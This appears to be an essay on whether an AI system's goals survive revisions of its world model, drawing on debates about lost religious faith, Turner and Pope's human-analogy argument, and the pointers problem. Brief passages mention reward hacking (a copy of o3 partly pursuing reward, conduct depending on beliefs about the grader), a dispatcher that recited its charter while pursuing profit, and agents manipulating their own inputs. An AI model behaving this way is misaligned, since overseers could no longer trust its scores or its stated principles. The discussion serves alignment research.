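Until someone runs an experiment like the one with the reef, people are the main source of evidence about what happens to a value when the reason for it disappears. Writers on AI alignment have argued since at least 2012 about how much we can learn about AI from this evidence. Some predict that an AI system's goals will survive a change of concepts because people's goals do. Others claim only that researchers should find out how people keep their goals through such a change.

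### People as working examples

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, argued in 2022 that their field was looking for solutions in the wrong place. The published suggestions for building the diamond machine start from an idealised agent like AIXI and look for a formula that would identify diamonds in whatever world model it learned. Turner compared this to a friend suggesting an exact latitude and longitude to search for a lost phone. The phone might be there, but the friend has no evidence for choosing that spot.

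Some people, on the other hand, already care about diamonds, so some real process has produced that care. Nobody can point to a process that has made AIXI care about diamonds. Turner imagined aliens who mention that they solved the alignment problem long ago, can't remember how, and leave behind a few billion working examples. Researchers would stop their other work to study the examples, and he thinks people are those examples. He also expects the first human-level AI systems to acquire their values more as a child does than as AIXI would.

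Turner's claim is more modest than the hopeful argument. He wants to understand the mechanism well enough to build a machine that cares about diamonds, or to adjust the process and get one that presses green buttons instead. He says he does not want to reason that slightly superhuman machines will keep their values just because people and dogs do. If people have some special feature without which they would grow quite different values, he would want to know that too. So he treats the premise that the same mechanism would be at work in an AI system as something to investigate.

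Pope gave reasons to expect some of the human evidence to carry over to AI. He argued that training an AI system is more like one person's learning over a lifetime than like evolution, because evolution shaped people's reward circuits and way of learning, and their goals came from what they learned. He was replying to pessimists, who often point out that evolution selected people for having descendants and that people then invented contraception. There are also billions of examples of individual learning, whereas humans evolved only once. Pope gave individual learning about 66 per cent of the weight in his thinking on the subject, evolution 4 per cent, and the rest to other sources such as economics and current machine learning.

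A critic objected that people's brain structure and reward circuits mostly stay the same, and that designers would have to find an equivalent for an AI system. Pope replied that designers had several options, such as training a model of reward on human judgments. He also cited people blind from birth, who develop ordinary human values even though they never receive the rewards that come through sight and their visual cortex is used for other functions. He concluded that values can't depend on getting every detail of the reward right. However, the two Iowa patients injured in infancy suggest that some parts of the brain matter much more than the visual cortex for developing ordinary values.

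Other critics thought that people care about one another partly because they have roughly equal power. They argued that people treat animals much worse, and that someone who had always been able to crush any opposition might not care about anyone. A defender of Turner's approach replied that no bird can lift a ton, but aeroplanes that use the same aerodynamics can. Another pointed out that vegans care about creatures far weaker than themselves. But vegans grew up among people who could resist them, and an AI system might not.

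### Physics students and the creator God

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, argues against a strong version of the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal. Its author accepts that a highly intelligent machine devoted to making paperclips is possible, but doubts that training, self-modification and competition would produce one. Among other things, the machine would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and keep spending resources on translating between the two.

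A commenter replied that people have no trouble keeping their goals when their world model changes. Physics undergraduates who learn quantum mechanics don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex. Another contributor answered that the effect depends on the revision, because ceasing to believe in an all-powerful and all-good creator can change a person's goals a great deal.

One objection is that this discussion understates how much quantum mechanics revises a world model. On one interpretation, physics describes a branching tree of histories instead of a single one. If so, the size of a revision tells us little about its effect on goals. A student can accept that there are many histories and still like Vermeer, because her liking never depended on how many there are. A believer who stops believing in a god removes only one being from her world model, but she may lose the reason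 for much of what she does.

The essay's author objected that a college course does not make anyone vastly more intelligent. The prediction was that a large rise in intelligence would bring many revisions, some of which would change goals. The evidence from students can't refute this, because a small risk per revision adds up over many revisions. If each revision has a 98 per cent chance of leaving a particular goal alone, a student who goes through one will almost certainly keep the goal, but a system that goes through 50 has only a 36 per cent chance of keeping it, assuming the risks are independent. They may not be, since a goal that has survived 20 revisions may be especially durable.

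An AI system might also go through its revisions quickly, whereas former believers often had years to work out what they still cared about. On AXRP, Armstrong cited a prediction by the alignment researcher Nate Soares that at some point it will become much easier to extend an AI system's capabilities to new situations than to extend its values. For this reason, Armstrong puts the extension of concepts at the centre of alignment.

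The essay also offers human history as weak evidence for its position. A primate's urge to explore the next valley has led to maps of the cosmic microwave background, and an appetite for status has led to rockets and to people who ruin their lives over chess. The author thinks these drives did not stay tied to their literal objects once they were attached to general intelligence. This is compatible with the evidence from the physics students, because their tastes stayed the same over one term, while the drives changed over thousands of years. If reflection did not tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AI systems, the author would count that as strong evidence against the essay. The Belgian leavers don't clearly support either side, since they changed on tradition but hardly at all on benevolence.

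### How much changes when God goes

Dai doubted that losing belief in God was a good test. A believer's ontology contains gods, herself, other people and matter, and an unbeliever's contains all of these except gods. Dai remarked that we could even treat the two as the same ontology, with the number of gods set to zero for the unbeliever. If that is right, losing belief is not a world-model revision as defined here, because it changes only how many of one kind of thing the person thinks exist, as when someone learns that a garden has no sparrows.

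He thought a more serious revision was still to come. In the model people use every day, a pain belongs to a person, and their values depend on that. Particle physics includes neither persons nor pains that belong to them. Even a selfish agent would have trouble, because it would need a detailed description of which particles counted as itself.

His account also explains the physics students. People keep their everyday ontology and values, and add some rules for consulting the new physics when they need it. A student can use quantum mechanics in an exam and still think of her friends as people. She kept her goals through the revision partly because she never applied it to them. Dai admired this solution but doubted that it would last. For example, someone who believes in giving everybody an equal vote would have a problem if people could run as software and one of them made a million copies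 of himself.

Like the student, a language model may be able to go on using "person" and "pain" after learning a better theory of both, because it learns from human text, which contains everyday concepts as well as physics. An agent like DreamerV3, whose internal state is a list of numbers with an encoding learned in training, has no such everyday vocabulary to keep using.

However, a small revision to a person's ontology can still change her life a great deal. A commenter under Dai's essay considered a believer who puts avoiding God's displeasure before everything else, so that her other values count only when God is indifferent between her options. In practice she will nearly always think that one option is at least slightly more likely to displease him, so her other values hardly ever decide anything. If she stops believing in God, those values decide everything, although neither she nor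 anyone else has seen how she acts on them. Something similar could happen to an AI system trained to put one rule above all others. Its lower-priority goals would have had little effect on its behavior, so its developers would have had little chance to correct them.

Dai did not assume that people's values always survive a change in their world model. Evolution built human world models piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate people's values into a better one. In that case, he wrote, nihilism might be a legitimate response. One reader described two weeks of depression after giving up the belief that the universe has a meaning. He then decided he cares about things because he is built to care, and he says he now loves life. His recovery is much like the one Yudkowsky expects of most people, though people who never recover are less likely to post such accounts.

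### Deciding afterwards what the value was

A commenter under Turner's essay argued instead that human values look stable because people, within their current limits, pick out the parts of themselves that stay the same and call them "our human values". In the commenter's view, if people could alter themselves and become much more intelligent, different parts would stay the same, and probably few of today's values would be among them.

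Turner asked whether the commenter, offered a range of pills with known effects on his values, would really choose one that replaced almost all of them. The commenter agreed that he had put the point the wrong way and used contraception as an example instead. For most of history, wanting sex and having children went together, but contraception separated them, and many people kept the sex. Today most of us would say that this respected what people had really valued, but people surveyed before contraception would have given very mixed answers. In the commenter's view, people keep some of their values, adjust others, and afterwards describe whatever they kept as their true values. He thought this was a real skill and wanted to automate it, but doubted that the human version would work all the way up to superintelligence. Turner replied that he wanted to learn the principles behind the skill,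 not copy it.

The same difficulty affects the surveys of people who left a religion. A woman of forty may say that her faith was always really about kindness. To check this, we would need to know what she would have said at twenty, and whether at that age she would have recognised her later values as her own.

### The believer and the successor

Ruthenis and one of his critics argued over this in the 2022 discussion where he told the story of the cake. Ruthenis listed three possibilities for someone who values faith in God and then learns that God does not exist. She may value faith for its own sake, in which case she will refuse to change her mind. She may value something that came with faith, such as a sense of purpose, and will now look for that directly. Or she may have wanted a true picture of the world and believed that God was in it. He thought the discovery would not damage her values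 in any of these cases.

The critic replied that a believer who loses her faith may be the same person afterwards but is not the same agent. He wrote that "one agent has simply died" and another has replaced it. He made the same argument about Ruthenis's example of people who learned that human beings are collections of atoms. In his view, medieval Christians were never persuaded of this. They died, and people with a different concept of a human being took over the word "we". He added that truly committed believers can't imagine themselves without their faith and would not accept the unbeliever who came after them as an heir.

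Ruthenis fairly restated this view as the claim that when a person's world turns out to contain nothing of value, the body keeps going and a new mind gradually forms from pieces of the old one. But he doubted that this happens in a crisis of faith. Believers may refuse to accept the people they would become without their faith only because religions encourage that attitude to keep members, and former believers often deny that anything important died. He also thought that something must guide the rebuilding, and that the person's deepest values were the obvious candidate.

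The critic then asked Ruthenis to imagine learning that his deepest goal, unknown to him, was to end the world, that everything he did had been serving it, and that he could stop himself only by jumping out of a window. Ruthenis allowed that he might jump, but said that by his own values it would be a mistake. This keeps his theory consistent, but it means that a person could be willing to die to defeat her own real values. Learning that such values survive every revision of the world model would do little to reassure AI designers.

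Another contributor suggested that faith need not change in response to the discovery. Mathematicians care about infinite objects that no physical thing matches, so a believer could coherently go on caring about a God who has no physical existence. That may be true, but a machine that reasoned this way would go on serving something that does not physically exist.

It is hard to say whether a person's earlier or later self should judge a change in their commitments. If developers saved a copy of an AI system before an update, they can at least ask the earlier version. Researchers can't consult a forty-year-old's twenty-year-old self, but they could ask believers now which commitments they would want to keep if they lost their faith.

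### When everything rests on the ancestors

The arguments so far mostly concern people who had other reasons for what they did. A harder case came up in a discussion of the *pointers problem*, Wentworth's name for the difficulty of directing an AI system at things that exist only as concepts in people's world models. One contributor had said that wanting ghosts to be happy leads to no crisis, since people can want this whether or not ghosts exist. A second contributor gave a different example, in which people justify almost everything they do by saying it makes their ancestors happy, and then conclude that their ancestors are not around to be happy or sad.

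The contributor listed four responses that a real person might be tempted to make. A hypothetical family can illustrate how they differ. The family leaves food at the graves, looks after its elderly parents and lets the eldest uncle choose its daughters' husbands, all to please the ancestors.

| Response | Food at the graves | Care of parents | Uncle's choice of husbands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up whatever the ancestors justified | Stops | Stops | Stops |
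| Keep everything, for its own sake | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Keep everything, and understand "pleasing the ancestors" more abstractly | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Keep most things, but change what the old belief had distorted | May continue | Continues | Stops |

The two families that keep every custom behave the same until someone finds a letter in which a great-grandmother asked her descendants not to waste food on her grave. The family that leaves food for the sake of the custom continues, while the one that does it to honour its ancestors' wishes stops.

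All four families have given up the same belief and adopted the same new world model, so neither the model nor the reason they used to give determines what they do next. The family in the last row has to judge which customs were good all along and which only seemed good because of the ancestors, and the discovery gives it no way to do so.

One proposal in the discussion was that an AI system should work out which concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and use the adjusted concepts. Another was that it should use its own, better beliefs to pursue what people value, but ask them whenever the result departs too far from what they would approve. The second system would show the family the letter before it stopped the food. That gives the decision back to people, provided the system can tell when to ask.

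### Keeping a goal and keeping the intended goal

*Ah Motiva 2* (2025), an essay on the idea of values, begins with the question of how to make a highly capable mind whose ultimate effects depend on the judgment of its human operators. Knowing that a goal survives a revision of the world model does not answer that question. A goal *persists* if the system still acts on it after the revision, while the revision is *faithful* if the system now does what its operators intended, including in cases they had not thought of.

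A fear or rule can outlast the belief behind it even when nobody wants it to. Former believers who still half fear hell are an example, since they themselves would rather not. Losing a rule can also be the desired result. If a dispatcher insists on rested crews because of a reef, and the reef is the shipowner's only concern, she would want him to drop the rule once he learns that there is no reef.

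Suppose that a system has ten rules, and that seven still serve their purpose after a revision. One copy of the system drops the three useless rules, while another drops three of the useful ones. Both copies keep seven rules, but the first makes the right choice on all ten and the second on only four. A researcher who counted surviving rules, much as surveys count surviving values, would give both copies the same score.

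Nearly all the human evidence is about whether people's morals persist after they lose their faith. It can't show whether those morals still match what was intended, because nobody designed them to a specification that researchers could check. A bishop might say that a kind atheist has lost the point of his religious upbringing, while the atheist's secular friends might say that he has finally understood it. An AI system's operators do have intentions for it, so they can compare its conduct with what they meant, at least in the cases they think to examine.

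Checking takes effort, and it may stop working. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares alignment to a pot that stays warm only while a burner heats it. Developers keep a model aligned by selecting against bad conduct, but the post suggests that this pressure may run out, as the burner's gas can. It hypothesises that models will drift even while developers go on selecting for apparent alignment, if they use fixed and unreliable measures. Putnam's church friends also supply continuing pressure, but unlike a fixed test, they can notice a new kind of failing and bring it up.

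### Three designs and their supports

Whether the human cases apply to a particular AI system depends on how it got its goal. A utility function written by a programmer has only the terms the programmer included. Feeling could help such an agent only as a goal defined over its own inputs, an option de Blanc considered and rejected. The closest human counterpart is a believer who has only one reason for everything, and the surveys include few such people.

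A reward-trained agent is harder to classify, because researchers disagree about what such training produces. A post from Redwood Research reviews the competing views. One is that reward gives the system a mixture of habits, each suited to particular situations. Another is that a powerful system might end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Either kind of system would score well in training, so developers could not tell from the scores which kind they have. The mixture of habits would be quite like a person's, and some habits might survive a revision of the world model that disrupted others. A system with one arbitrary goal would be closer to the written formula, but nobody would know what its formula was. Some researchers expect a system that pursues the reward itself, as the later copy of o3 partly did, and its good conduct would depend on what it believed about the grader.

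Language models can learn several reasons for the same rule, both from a developer's documents and from the ordinary human writing in their training data, most of which condemns cruelty without mentioning any developer. They are therefore the most likely of the three to keep a value after losing one reason for it, as a former believer does. But these reasons help only if the model's behavior depends on them, and it may not. The dispatcher, for example, recited its charter while pursuing profit.

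| Design | Feeling | Community | Second reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written utility function | None, unless the goal concerns the agent's own inputs, which it may then manipulate | People can correct the formula or switch the agent off | Only the terms its programmer wrote |
| Reward-trained agent | A learned estimate of reward, which stays accurate only while real rewards continue | People who score and retrain it, though often with fixed tests | Perhaps several learned habits, but nobody has a list of them |
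| Language model taught in text | Nothing comparable after training, though it may have learned human reactions from text | Instructions, reviewers, retraining and saved earlier copies | Many, from documents and ordinary writing, but a few contrary examples can override them |
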